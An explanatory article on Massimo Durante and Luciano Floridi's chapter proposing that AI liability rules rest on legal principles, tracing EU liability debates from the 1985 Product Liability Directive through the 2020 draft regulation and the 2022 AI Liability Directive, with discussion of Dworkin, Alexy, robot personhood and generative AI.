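# Massimo Durante and Luciano Floridi on basing AI liability rules on legal principles

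## Liability for harm caused by AI and the European debate up to 2020

"A Legal Principles-Based Framework for AI Liability Regulation", by Massimo Durante and Luciano Floridi, appeared in November 2022 as chapter 7 of *The 2021 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*. They propose that lawmakers base the rules on who pays for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) on legal principles, which are general standards that give a reason for a decision but that other reasons can outweigh. Durante is professor of philosophy of law and legal informatics at the University of Turin, according to the Nexa Center's profile *Massimo Durante*. Floridi is a philosopher best known for his work on the philosophy of information. Durante's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2017 guide to Floridi's philosophy, Italian translations of Floridi's books, including *The Fourth Revolution*, and a fellowship on European AI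 policy from September 2020 to January 2021, which Google funded and Floridi directed with the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo.

### Kinds of liability, and why AI strains them

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. It is distinct from criminal punishment. A court may fine a driver who runs over a pedestrian, but the pedestrian needs a civil claim to get her hospital bills paid. What she has to prove depends on the kind of liability she relies on.

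If the driver was reading a message, the pedestrian can invoke fault-based liability. This arises only if the defendant failed to meet a required standard of conduct, so she must show that he drove carelessly. For car accidents, many national laws instead apply strict liability, which arises from causing the harm, whether or not the defendant was at fault. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* (2022) notes, strict liability comes in degrees, and a defendant can usually still plead *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event. If the driver was careful but the brakes failed because of a faulty part, the pedestrian can turn to product liability, which makes the producer pay for harm caused by a defective product. She has to prove the defect, but not fault.

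Each of these claims is harder to make when the car is replaced by a driverless delivery vehicle whose software learned to steer from data. The company running the vehicle may have chosen a reputable model, watched over it and installed every update. No person chose the swerve that injured the pedestrian, so there may be no careless act. Learned software is also opaque, meaning that even an engineer may struggle to explain why it produced a particular output. The European Parliament warned in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) that opacity could make it "extremely expensive or even impossible" to find out who controlled the risk, or which code, input or data caused the harm.

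The same opacity makes a product liability claim difficult. One bad swerve does not prove a defect, since a well-made learning system also errs sometimes, and the software may have changed since the vehicle left the factory. Strict liability removes the arguments about carelessness and defects, but the law still has to decide which systems it covers and who pays. An ordinary car's owner could pay, but harm from the delivery vehicle may involve its owner, the firm that supplies the map data, the firm that sends the updates, and perhaps a hacker. If the pedestrian cannot attribute the harm to any of them, she faces a liability gap, in which AI causes harm and the law cannot readily assign responsibility to anyone.

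### From defective products to electronic persons

For most of this debate, the main EU-wide liability rules covered defective products. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive, made producers liable without fault because its drafters saw no other way to apportion the risks of modern industrial production fairly. A product is defective under Article 6 when it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect". The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. She must sue within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights end ten years after the producer put the item into circulation.

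Several of these provisions fit AI badly. The directive defines a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, without mentioning software, and in 2020 Parliament was still asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to clarify whether digital content counted. A producer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, which helps the maker of a system that learns or receives updates after sale. Under the development risk defence, the producer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member States could choose to exclude this defence.

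The European Parliament addressed the problem in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. Parliament argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they resemble simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user, and that where a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would not identify who should pay. This second claim was too sweeping, because Parliament had acknowledged a few recitals earlier that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on tracing the harm to a human decision.

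The resolution asked the Commission to study a list of remedies. Most were financial: compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, limited liability for people who pay into the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. In the last item, which became famous, Parliament suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The robot itself would then owe the compensation, much as a company owes its own debts. Since a robot has no money, people would have to provide it with funds or insure it, and they can set up a fund or an insurance policy without making the robot a person.

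The reaction was hostile. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had written an open letter to the Commission. They called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that legal status for robots could breach human rights. Electronic personhood had only been one option for study, and Parliament had written in 2017 that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

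The Commission's own advisers also rejected the idea. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), found that existing national law gave victims at least basic protection and that robots did not need legal personality, because existing people or organisations could and should answer for the harm. It recommended adjustments instead:

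- Strict liability for the operator of technology that may typically cause significant harm in non-private places, such as robots on the street.
- Producers' liability for defects that appear after sale, as long as the producer still controls the updates, and no development risk defence.
- A duty on producers to build in logging where the records would typically be essential for establishing what went wrong. If logs are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption: it would take as true whatever the logs should have helped her prove, until the other side disproved it.
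- Liability for using an autonomous system in place of a human helper on the same terms as liability for the helper.

The group based its recommendations on several reasons for moving a loss from the victim to someone else. It asked whose objectionable behaviour caused the damage, who benefited from the activity, who controlled the risk, and who could have avoided or insured the loss most cheaply. The answers can be different people. The shop that uses the delivery vehicle benefits from it, while the software company may have more control over how it drives. For that case, the group recommended strict liability for whichever operator had more control.

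### The 2020 draft regulation

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament cannot table EU legislation itself, so it asked the Commission to do so and annexed a complete draft. It wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State, where a directive would have left each state to write its own version. (The Commission responded in September 2022 with a different text, the proposed AI Liability Directive on fault-based claims.)

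The draft deals only with claims against operators, of which it recognises two kinds. A frontend operator, such as the shop with the delivery vehicle, has a degree of control over a risk connected with running the system and benefits from running it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has a degree of control. The company behind the driving software might be one. Unlike the expert group, Parliament made all operators jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from either one. An operator who has paid her in full can then recover a share from the other, in proportion to how much control each had. If the backend operator already counts as a producer under the 1985 directive, that directive applies to it instead.

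Everything else depends on whether the system is high-risk. The draft defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomously operating system to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". An annex was to list every high-risk system, and the Commission was to review the list at least every six months, but Parliament left the annex blank. A committee draft from April 2020 had listed unmanned aircraft, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places.

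The operator of a listed system is strictly liable. It cannot defend itself by showing that it took every care or that the machine acted autonomously. *Force majeure* remains a defence, and victims receive less if they contributed to the accident. Frontend operators must insure the system's operations, and backend operators their services. In return, the draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Victims of the same operation share the cap. If a delivery vehicle injures four people and each is owed €1 million, each receives €500,000. Claims for death or injury expire after 30 years. Claims for property or economic loss expire 10 years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that led to it, whichever comes first.

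Operators of all other systems face fault-based liability, with a rebuttable presumption that they were at fault. An operator can rebut it by proving that someone activated the system without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions. Otherwise it must prove that it was diligent in choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. If a hacker interfered with the system and cannot be found or has no money, the operator still pays. National law sets the amounts and time limits of compensation, and the draft requires neither insurance nor a ceiling.

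In the resolution, members also wanted strict liability for an unlisted system that had repeatedly caused serious harm, but no article of the draft provides for this.

### Parliament's reasons and the problem of the ceilings

The European Parliament focused on operators, those who run AI systems, largely because existing law already covered the other parties. Producers were liable for defects under the 1985 directive, which Parliament thought needed updating but had worked for over thirty years. National fault-based law usually covered hackers, since hacking is itself a wrongful act. Members compared the operator to a car owner, who controls a risk to others, and added that the operator will often be the first party a victim can identify. A passer-by injured by a company's machine has no contract with the company and may not even know that an AI system was involved, so under ordinary law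 she would have to prove the company was at fault. The presumption of fault removes that burden, and strict liability makes the operator liable even without fault where the danger to the public is greatest.

The compulsory insurance was modelled on motor insurance. Members conceded that high-risk systems were still very rare and that insurers lacked data on them, and they worried that high premiums would hold back research. They nevertheless rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

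The ceilings are the weakest part of the draft. *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary written after the vote, points out that, perversely, a victim of a high-risk system can recover only up to the limit, while a victim of an ordinary system can recover whatever national law allows, which in France or Belgium may include losses the draft leaves out. If the pedestrian's injuries cost her €3 million, she gets at most €2 million from the operator of a listed vehicle but might get the full sum from the operator of an unlisted one. The objection is right about the amounts but understates the importance of certainty. The operator of the unlisted vehicle pays nothing if it proves its diligence, and may be uninsured if it does not. Even so, a severely injured person could reasonably prefer the regime for less dangerous systems.

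Parliament's own justification for the figures fails because it overlooks operations that harm several people, who must share a single ceiling under the draft. Parliament defended a much lower limit than the one in the 1985 directive, which lets Member States cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at no less than 70 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). It argued that a defect can affect a whole product line, whereas a claim against an operator concerns one person and one operation. In 2017 Parliament had also insisted that future legislation should not restrict damages for personal injury merely because a non-human agent caused the injury.

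Members had called for "uniform, principle-based and future-proof legislation" and placed eight principles at the head of the annex. Some are aims of economic policy, such as full harmonisation and avoiding red tape. Another entitles citizens to the same level of protection whether or not an AI system caused the harm, and another is that the legislator should balance protection of the public against incentives to invest. A €2 million ceiling favours investment at the expense of equal protection, and the annex does not explain why investment should carry more weight there.

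## The principles Durante and Floridi propose as a basis for liability rules

Jakob Mökander and Marta Ziosi edited the yearbook in which the chapter appeared, and all its contributors belonged to the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute. The electronic edition came out on 7 November 2022 and the hardcover two days later. Springer describes the chapters as part of a wider move from "soft ethics" to "hard governance". Because the chapter is behind a paywall, the text below explains legal theory and earlier work by Durante and Floridi, which the chapter may or may not rely on. It does not list the principles the chapter names or give the chapter's verdict on the 2020 draft regulation.

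Google is among the companies that AI liability rules would bind, so it is fair to ask whether the chapter came out of Durante's Google-funded fellowship. The fellowship belonged to a project called the European AI Policy Network. Parliament adopted its draft regulation in the second month of the fellowship. Durante's *Curriculum Vitae* cannot settle the question, because it gives no topic for his work there and its list of publications stops at 2019, though the document dates from 2023.

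### Rules and principles

The usual account of the difference between rules and principles comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in "The Model of Rules" (1967). He argued that a rule applies in an all-or-nothing way. For example, the 1985 Product Liability Directive gives a victim three years to sue, so if she sues after four and no exception applies, she loses, however badly she was hurt. A principle only gives a court a reason to decide one way, which the court must weigh against other reasons.

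One of Dworkin's examples was the case of Claus Henningsen, who bought a car under a contract that limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts. The steering failed while his wife was driving, and she was injured. No statute or settled rule prevented the manufacturer from relying on the contract, and the principle that people must keep the bargains they sign favored the manufacturer's position. In 1960 the Supreme Court of New Jersey nevertheless held the manufacturer liable. The judges reasoned that freedom of contract has limits, that the maker of a complex and dangerous product has a special responsibility to the public, and that courts should not enforce an unfair bargain.

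Freedom of contract was outweighed in that case but remained part of the law. In Dworkin's account, conflicting principles both stay valid, and the one outweighed in one case may prevail in another with different facts. Rules differ because lawmakers or judges must resolve a contradiction between them by dropping one or writing an exception into it.

Dworkin also distinguished principles, which state what justice or fairness requires, from policies, which set goals for the community, such as economic growth. By that test, the economic aims among the European Parliament's eight "principles" of 2020 are policies, while equal protection for victims is a principle. The distinction matters because Dworkin thought that an individual's rights normally outweigh the general benefit. By putting equal protection and investment on one list, Parliament gave up the priority of rights.

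The chapter's title refers to *legal* principles, though Floridi was better known for ethical ones. He and Josh Cowls had reduced the many published codes of AI ethics to five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Anyone who wants to build such principles into a machine must first choose a moral theory. *Criteria for a Theory of Functional Responsibility for AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero, 2026) calls this a significant obstacle. A legal principle has a source that courts already recognise, such as a treaty, a constitution or a line of judgments, so much of the choice has already been made. Law and ethics still address the same issues. In *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, Sartor treats both as guidance on AI's effects on individuals, society and the environment, and asks how far their demands differ.

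The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disputed Dworkin's sharp distinction between rules and principles. In "Legal Principles and the Limits of Law" (1971), he argued that rules can also conflict and give way without ceasing to be valid, and that principles differ mainly in prescribing less specific actions. Raz seems to be right, since a liability statute with many words like "reasonable" and "diligent", such as the 2020 draft regulation, falls somewhere between the two. On his view, a framework can be more or less principles-based, and the useful question is which decisions lawmakers should leave open.

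### Responsibility without fault

Floridi's "Faultless responsibility", published in 2016 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, deals with harm that nobody intended and that no single careless act explains. He calls the cause a distributed moral action, in which many small actions, each morally neutral, interact to produce something good or bad. The agents may be people, programs, or teams of people working through software.

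Suppose that four contributors lie behind an injury to the pedestrian from the earlier example:

- A map company refreshes its street data once a day, like its competitors.
- A software firm sends out an update that makes the delivery vehicle brake more gently for uncertain obstacles, because sharp braking had caused rear-end collisions.
- The shop moves its deliveries to dusk, when the streets are quieter.
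- A routing program picks the fastest way, which leads down a lane where builders put up scaffolding that morning.

The pedestrian steps into the road to get around the scaffolding, and the vehicle brakes too late. She might have escaped injury if any of the contributors to the accident had acted differently, but each had a sensible reason for what it did, so a court looking for a careless act could find none.

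Floridi first identifies the harm, then the network of agents whose interactions caused it. By default, he assigns full responsibility to every agent in the network that was causally relevant, whatever its intentions, so each of the four is responsible for the whole harm rather than a quarter of it. Other considerations can override this default. If the map had played no part because the vehicle was steering by camera alone, the map company would not be held responsible.

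Floridi adapts three ideas. The first is backpropagation, which engineers use to train neural networks. It starts from an error in the output and works back through the layers, adjusting each connection. Floridi similarly sends responsibility back through the network of agents so that the network produces a better outcome next time. The second idea is strict liability, from law. The third is common knowledge, from logic, which means that every agent knows that all of them are responsible, knows that the others know it, and so on. This gives the software firm a reason to ask how old the map data is before it softens the brakes, and gives the shop a reason to ask what changed in the last update.

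This is a theory of moral responsibility, so it needs adapting before it can be applied to civil liability. Four agents can each be fully to blame, but a pedestrian with €1 million of losses should receive €1 million in total. The nearest legal device is joint and several liability, as in the 2020 draft regulation. Floridi's default of equal responsibility is of little use when whoever has paid her seeks a share from the others. Unlike Parliament's test of control, it gives no reason to charge the software firm more than the map company.

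The routing program poses a further difficulty because it is part of Floridi's network but owns nothing, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make it safer. In a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents, Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a program can be accountable for what it does without being responsible in the way people are, and that the fitting response is to modify it or take it out of service. That may prevent another accident, but the law still has to hold a person or company behind the program liable for the hospital bill.

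It is also unclear where the network ends. The builders' scaffolding was causally relevant, and so was the council that licensed it. Courts limit such chains with tests of foreseeability and remoteness. A liability rule modelled on faultless responsibility would need something similar, or every firm near an accident would have to insure against all of it. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) also discuss shared responsibility for a complex technology in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. An overlap is better than a gap for the pedestrian, since she has someone to sue, but worse for a small supplier that ends up as the only defendant with money.

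### The case against robots as legal persons

If the routing program cannot pay, a lawmaker could give it a fund and a legal identity, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017. Floridi and Taddeo rejected this idea in a short 2018 piece in *Nature*, "Romans would have denied robots legal personhood". They argued that electronic personhood would wrongly shift responsibility and liability to robots for mistakes people had made in designing, selling or using them, and that those people would then have less reason to be careful. Under Roman law, enslaved people were property although they acted on their own judgment, and their owners were liable for harm they did. Floridi and Taddeo thought that modern law should likewise keep liability with the humans in control.

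The incentive argument is sound, though limited. A company that could place each vehicle in its own legal shell holding €50,000 would have a strong reason to do so and leave the pedestrian to sue the shell.

The Roman comparison gives Durante and Floridi less support. An owner whose slave had injured someone could usually choose between paying the damages and handing the slave over to the victim, so his loss could not exceed the slave's value. Under a similar rule today, the shop could settle a €3 million claim by giving the pedestrian the delivery vehicle. Roman law also let an owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and creditors could often claim only up to the value of that fund. Ugo Pagallo, Durante's colleague at Turin and his co-author on several papers, proposed a digital *peculium* for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Roman law therefore limited an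 owner's liability without making the slave a person, and robot owners could seek the same limit, so refusing robots personhood does not by itself keep the full liability on humans.

Others defend legal personality for AI. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* criticises Parliament for abandoning the idea in 2020. Another paper, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, makes a functionalist case in which a system would receive whatever legal positions serve a purpose, with liability as one of the main grounds. On this approach, legal personality does not imply that a robot thinks or deserves respect; companies have it because it is convenient. This is a good answer to anyone who finds robot persons absurd, but it does not address Floridi and Taddeo's objection, which was about what the people behind the robot would do. A functionalist could meet that objection by requiring enough capital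 or insurance to cover serious injuries, though neither requirement depends on personhood.

### Weighing one principle against another

Keeping liability with people doesn't settle how much they should pay, and principles conflict on that question. Durante wrote about such conflicts in "Dealing with Legal Conflicts in the Information Society", a 2013 article in *Philosophy & Technology*. He used the example of the clash between security and civil rights online. Politicians often call for a fair balance between the two, and Durante asked what that phrase can mean in legal theory, which kinds of conflict balancing can deal with, and what conditions a balance requires.

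The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives the most developed account in legal theory of how principles produce rules. He defines a principle as a requirement to realise something as far as the facts and competing principles allow. When two principles collide, a judge or lawmaker decides which one takes precedence under the given conditions. That decision produces a rule that a firm can look up. Whenever those conditions hold, the consequence required by the principle that took precedence follows.

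Alexy expressed the weighing as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The subscripts stand for the two principles. I₁ is how seriously a measure would interfere with the first principle, and I₂ is how seriously omitting the measure would interfere with the second. On his simplest scale, light, moderate and serious interference count as 1, 2 and 4. A is the weight of each principle in the abstract. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. It is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the first principle takes precedence and the measure is not allowed. If W is exactly 1, the lawmaker is free to choose.

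The €2 million ceiling in the 2020 draft regulation can serve as a test. It sets the protection of a person's physical integrity, guaranteed by Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, against the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. If the two have equal abstract weight, A cancels out. Under the ceiling, a pedestrian with €3 million of losses would certainly go uncompensated for a third of them, which is serious (4 × 1). Without it, operators would pay more for insurance. That effect can be rated moderate, and only plausible, since insurers had little data on AI systems (2 × ½). W is then 4, so the ceiling fails. The resulting rule would be that when a high-risk system injures someone, its operator compensates the whole loss.

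An insurer might score it differently. If cover is compulsory and no company will offer unlimited cover, operators cannot trade, which is serious and, in the insurer's view, certain (4 × 1). Public health care will meet many of the pedestrian's costs, so her shortfall is moderate (2 × 1). W is then ½, so the ceiling stays.

The arithmetic does not settle the question, and critics of Alexy are right that the numbers can make a judgment look like a measurement. But it does show that the two sides disagree mostly about whether insurers would offer uncapped cover. Compulsory motor insurance in France and the United Kingdom covers personal injury without limit. The comparison is imperfect because insurers have had a century of car accidents from which to work out their premiums, but it favours the first calculation.

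### Conflict and uncertainty

A firm deciding whether to put delivery vehicles on the street wants to know what an accident will cost. If a court will decide by weighing protection against innovation, lawyers for the firm and for an injured pedestrian can only guess the outcome. Even people who start from the same considerations reach different rules, as the Commission's expert group and the European Parliament did for vehicles with two operators.

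AI ethics had already faced a version of this difficulty, because its principles alone had left developers without instructions. *From What to How* (2019), a review Floridi co-authored, therefore surveyed tools for putting ethical principles into practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*, Albanese (2026) adds a reason why companies should not write those instructions themselves. A company can compare the cost of a safety measure with the accidents it would prevent, but it should not trade away other people's fundamental rights. Where those rights are at stake, he argues, regulators must set specific safety requirements.

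The best reply is that the principles should guide lawmakers. Parliament or the Commission would weigh them once, in public, and enact the result as a rule that sets out which cases it covers, who is liable and for how much. Firms and victims would need to read only the rule. Courts would return to the principles only where the text is unclear or doesn't cover a new kind of system.

Antunes (2023) reasons in this way in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*. He considers both the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious risk before the science is certain, and the innovation principle, which asks lawmakers to consider how a measure would affect new technology. From how the two principles relate and what is distinctive about AI, he concludes that adjusting fault-based liability is not enough and that the EU needs compensation funds for injuries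 caused by high-risk systems. The two principles do not have equal standing in law, however. The EU treaties mention precaution in the article on environmental policy but contain no innovation principle, which industry groups promoted in the 2010s. Anyone who bases liability rules on *legal* principles has to decide whether to include one this recent.

*Bridging the liability gaps* first examines hypothetical accidents under contract law, product liability, compulsory insurance, company law and legal personhood, and only then draws up principles for a liability regime. This order helps anyone worried about vagueness, because each principle comes with cases.

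Some uncertainty would remain even with careful drafting, but the law of Italy, Durante and Floridi's own country, suggests that it is tolerable. Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable for the harm it causes unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to avoid it. The article doesn't list dangerous activities, so judges have built up a list case by case since 1942, and in 2003 the legislature applied the article to the processing of personal data. Italian firms can now predict fairly well whether their business counts as dangerous, although early litigants could not, and some went through years of appeals to find out.

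## The Commission's 2022 proposals, Floridi's later papers and the chapter's reception

On 28 September 2022, forty days before the chapter appeared, the European Commission responded to Parliament's 2020 request with two proposals. One would revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), dealt with fault-based claims. Durante and Floridi were writing for a yearbook dated 2021, so they had presumably finished before either text was public.

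Parliament had asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. The Commission instead kept each Member State's fault-based rules and changed only how a victim proves her case. National law would still define fault, decide which losses a victim can recover and divide liability among several defendants. Member States could also keep or adopt rules that favoured victims more, including strict liability.

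### How a victim would have proved her case

The pedestrian hit by the delivery vehicle needs records that the companies hold. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems and still a draft in 2022, makes companies document and log high-risk systems, but it gives an injured person no right to see the records. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let her ask a court for them. "High-risk" here refers to the categories in the AI Act. (The AI Act leaves cars largely to separate legislation on vehicle approval, so suppose that the delivery vehicle is a slow robot that counts as high-risk machinery.)

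She would first have to ask for the evidence from the provider (the company that put the system on the market) or the user, here the shop. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure before suing anyone, provided she presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The judge could order a company to disclose what was necessary and proportionate to her claim, while restricting who saw trade secrets. Once she had sued, the judge could also order a company to preserve evidence. If she had sued only the shop, she could get an order against the software firm only after making all proportionate attempts to obtain the evidence from the shop.

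A defendant that defied such an order during the lawsuit would face a presumption of non-compliance. Suppose the pedestrian sues the software firm and the court orders it to hand over its tests of braking at dusk. If the firm withholds them, the court presumes the breach of duty that the tests would have helped her prove, such as a failure to make the system accurate enough. The firm could rebut this with evidence that it had met the duty. Refusing her request before any court order would not trigger the presumption.

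Proving fault is not enough, because she must also connect the fault to her injury. The Commission divided this connection into two links. One runs from the fault to the AI system's output, such as a decision to brake late, and the other from the output to the injury. Under Article 4, a court would presume only the link from fault to output, and only if all of these conditions held:

- The pedestrian had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The defendant must have broken a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
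- In the circumstances, the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- She had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused her injury.

The commentary *Towards a New Regime of Civil Liability for AI Systems* treats these conditions as three separate scenarios, any of which would trigger the presumption. This makes the proposal look much more favourable to victims than it was.

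The Commission gave the example of a system that causes damage outside its intended area of operation. If the shop had sent the robot down a lane that the instructions ruled out, and it hit the pedestrian there, a court could presume that this breach led to the late braking. The court could not presume this if the shop had merely failed to register the robot with an authority. Against the provider of a high-risk system, the pedestrian could rely only on breaches of listed AI Act requirements, which cover training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and prompt corrective action.

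The shop could rebut the presumption of causality by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. It might replay the sensor data and show that the robot would have braked just as late in a permitted street. It could also block the presumption by showing that the pedestrian had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. For systems outside the high-risk category, a court would apply the presumption only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. The presumption would not apply to private users who switched a system on and let it run as intended.

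None of this would help the pedestrian if, as in the earlier example, the map company, the software firm and the shop had all been careful. She could not prove fault, so a court would have no reason to presume a causal link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament, Bertolini (2025) likewise found that the presumption offered claimants limited benefit compared with what they had to prove first.

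### Why the Commission chose the milder approach

The Commission started from the principle that people harmed by AI should have the same level of protection as other victims. Parliament had also adopted this principle in 2020. The Commission tied it to rights in the EU Charter, including the rights to an effective remedy and to physical integrity. This is at least the kind of foundation that Durante and Floridi call for.

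Yet Parliament and the Commission drew different rules from the principle of equal protection, because its result depends on which victims are compared. Under fault-based law, a pedestrian knocked over by a careful human courier usually gets nothing, so on that comparison equal protection doesn't require compensation for a pedestrian hit by a careful firm's robot. Parliament's comparison with a car owner, who is often liable without fault, is better for a heavy machine on a public street, but not for a program that sorts job applications.

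Proportionality, the principle that the EU may not do more than its aim requires, also favoured a mild measure. The Commission described rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool available and rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, which it thought might hamper innovation. It compared three options: easing the burden of proof, combining this with strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain uses, or easing the burden first and reviewing the case for strict liability later. The staged option ranked highest. Member states would have had two years after the directive entered into force to pass national legislation, and the review would have come five years after that deadline, so victims could have waited seven years for a report on whether strict liability was needed.

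The public consultation had drawn 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Google, which funded Durante's fellowship, warned of "a profound chilling effect on innovation and digitization in Europe", as *Towards a New Regime of Civil Liability for AI Systems* reports.

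The Commission also argued that AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. This is a weak reason for delay, because strict liability costs little while such products are rare, and a company can plan more easily if it knows the rule before it buys a fleet. Insurers' lack of data is a better reason, and the Commission wanted the review to look at what cover they had developed by then.

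### Hacker's case for strict liability

Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the two proposals a "half-hearted approach" in *The European AI Liability Directives*. He thought they went in the right direction but relied too heavily on disclosure and narrow presumptions, and he wanted a single regulation with uniform rules to replace them. He also thought the contrast between the fault-based directive and supposedly strict product liability was fictional. He has a point, since under either proposal a victim could base her case on a company's failure to meet mandatory safety requirements.

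Hacker would reserve truly strict liability for high-risk systems that, from society's point of view, should not cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Other systems unavoidably harm some people by ranking and rejecting them, since a credit-scoring program that accepted everyone would be useless. Providers of these systems would face only rebuttable presumptions of defect and causality. Consumers who use AI would generally be liable only for ordinary fault. Companies would gain certainty from safe harbours, which are standards (numerical where possible) that protect companies that meet them from liability.

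This distinction gives a reason to treat the delivery robot and the credit-scoring program differently. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not, because both can appear on it. However, the same program can do both kinds of harm. The harm is part of the credit-scoring program's purpose when it rejects an applicant who could not repay, but not when it rejects her because of her ethnic origin. Classifying the harm would be more accurate than classifying the system. Hacker also proposes replacing strict liability with presumptions in cases involving small and medium-sized companies. If the shop is a small business, the pedestrian loses the main benefit of his scheme, although her injuries are the same.

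### The information gap

In 2023 Floridi returned to AI liability in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, a paper with five co-authors, including Taddeo and both editors of the yearbook (Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues 2023). They argued that closing the liability gap requires first closing an "information gap", because a victim may not know that an AI system was involved or that it harmed her. The pedestrian at least knows that something hit her. But if a job site never shows a woman its better-paid vacancies, she gets no rejection letter, so nothing prompts her to go to court.

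One of their three criticisms of the directive was that it would make national laws less fragmented but leave victims uncertain, since their treatment would still depend on the country and on AI Act definitions that were not yet final. Ziosi and colleagues added that companies would have an incentive to operate where liability is laxer. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, however, so a company would have to give up the stricter country's customers to benefit, which weakens the incentive. The uncertainty is a stronger objection, because a judge in each case would have to decide what was "plausible", "proportionate", "reasonably likely" or "excessively difficult".

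Ziosi and colleagues also objected that the Commission had prioritised disclosure about high-risk systems over making people aware that they had been harmed. They were right, as the job site shows. Their remaining criticism was that the directive would shift the claimant's burden from proving fault to obtaining and understanding evidence. If anything, this understates the burden, because unless the defendant defied a court order, the claimant would have to obtain the evidence, pay someone to explain it and still prove fault.

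They misread the proposal when they wrote that disclosure extends to opaque systems outside the high-risk category. The paragraph they cite, Article 4(5), concerns only the presumption of causality. The correct reading strengthens their case, because the directive would have given victims of these systems no access to records.

Ziosi and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Guidance on how the two directives fit together, including where strict liability suits AI better than fault.
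- Incentives to build systems that are simpler, less autonomous and easier to interpret, such as a lighter approval procedure under the AI Act.
- Incentives for providers to share information with trusted third parties, such as independent auditors, so that groups at higher risk of bias or error receive a warning.
- Clearer definitions and requirements in the AI Act, on which both directives depend.

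Only the recommendation on auditors would help the woman on the job site. It could work well with the Commission's plan to let organisations sue on behalf of many victims, since an audit would supply the facts needed to make a claim plausible. But a company has little reason to volunteer for an audit that may lead to a lawsuit, so a legal duty would be more reliable than an incentive. The advice on interpretable systems would do little to help the pedestrian, since the robot needs an opaque neural network to recognise a person in camera images.

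Hacker's strict liability would help the pedestrian more, but it would not help the woman on the job site until someone told her what had happened.

### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Commission published its proposals. EU lawmakers then added a separate category to the AI Act for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, while the liability directive still referred to the older high-risk category. In *Generative AI in EU law*, Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari and colleagues (2024) considered how this mismatch would affect victims. Floridi is one of the five authors, but they credit the liability section to Novelli, Casolari and Hacker, so that section is weak evidence of Floridi's views.

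Novelli and colleagues recommended applying disclosure and the presumption of causality to all general-purpose models, with exemptions for low-risk uses such as video games. They argued that providers must document these models anyway. They also opposed relying on computing power to identify the riskiest models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a smaller model can be just as dangerous in the wrong setting.

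Training documentation does not show a model's answers to a particular user, and the AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to log every event. Novelli and colleagues therefore wanted disclosure to include the time and nature of the incident, records of the user's exchanges with the model and information about the training data. Their list is more useful than the Commission's text, which did not specify what a company must disclose.

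Their suggested test for fault is less convincing. The AI Act requires providers to assess risks in light of a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks until someone adapts it. The test would judge providers partly by how well they control the randomness of a model's answers. Less randomness makes answers more consistent but not necessarily correct, since a model can give the same wrong dose of a medicine every time.

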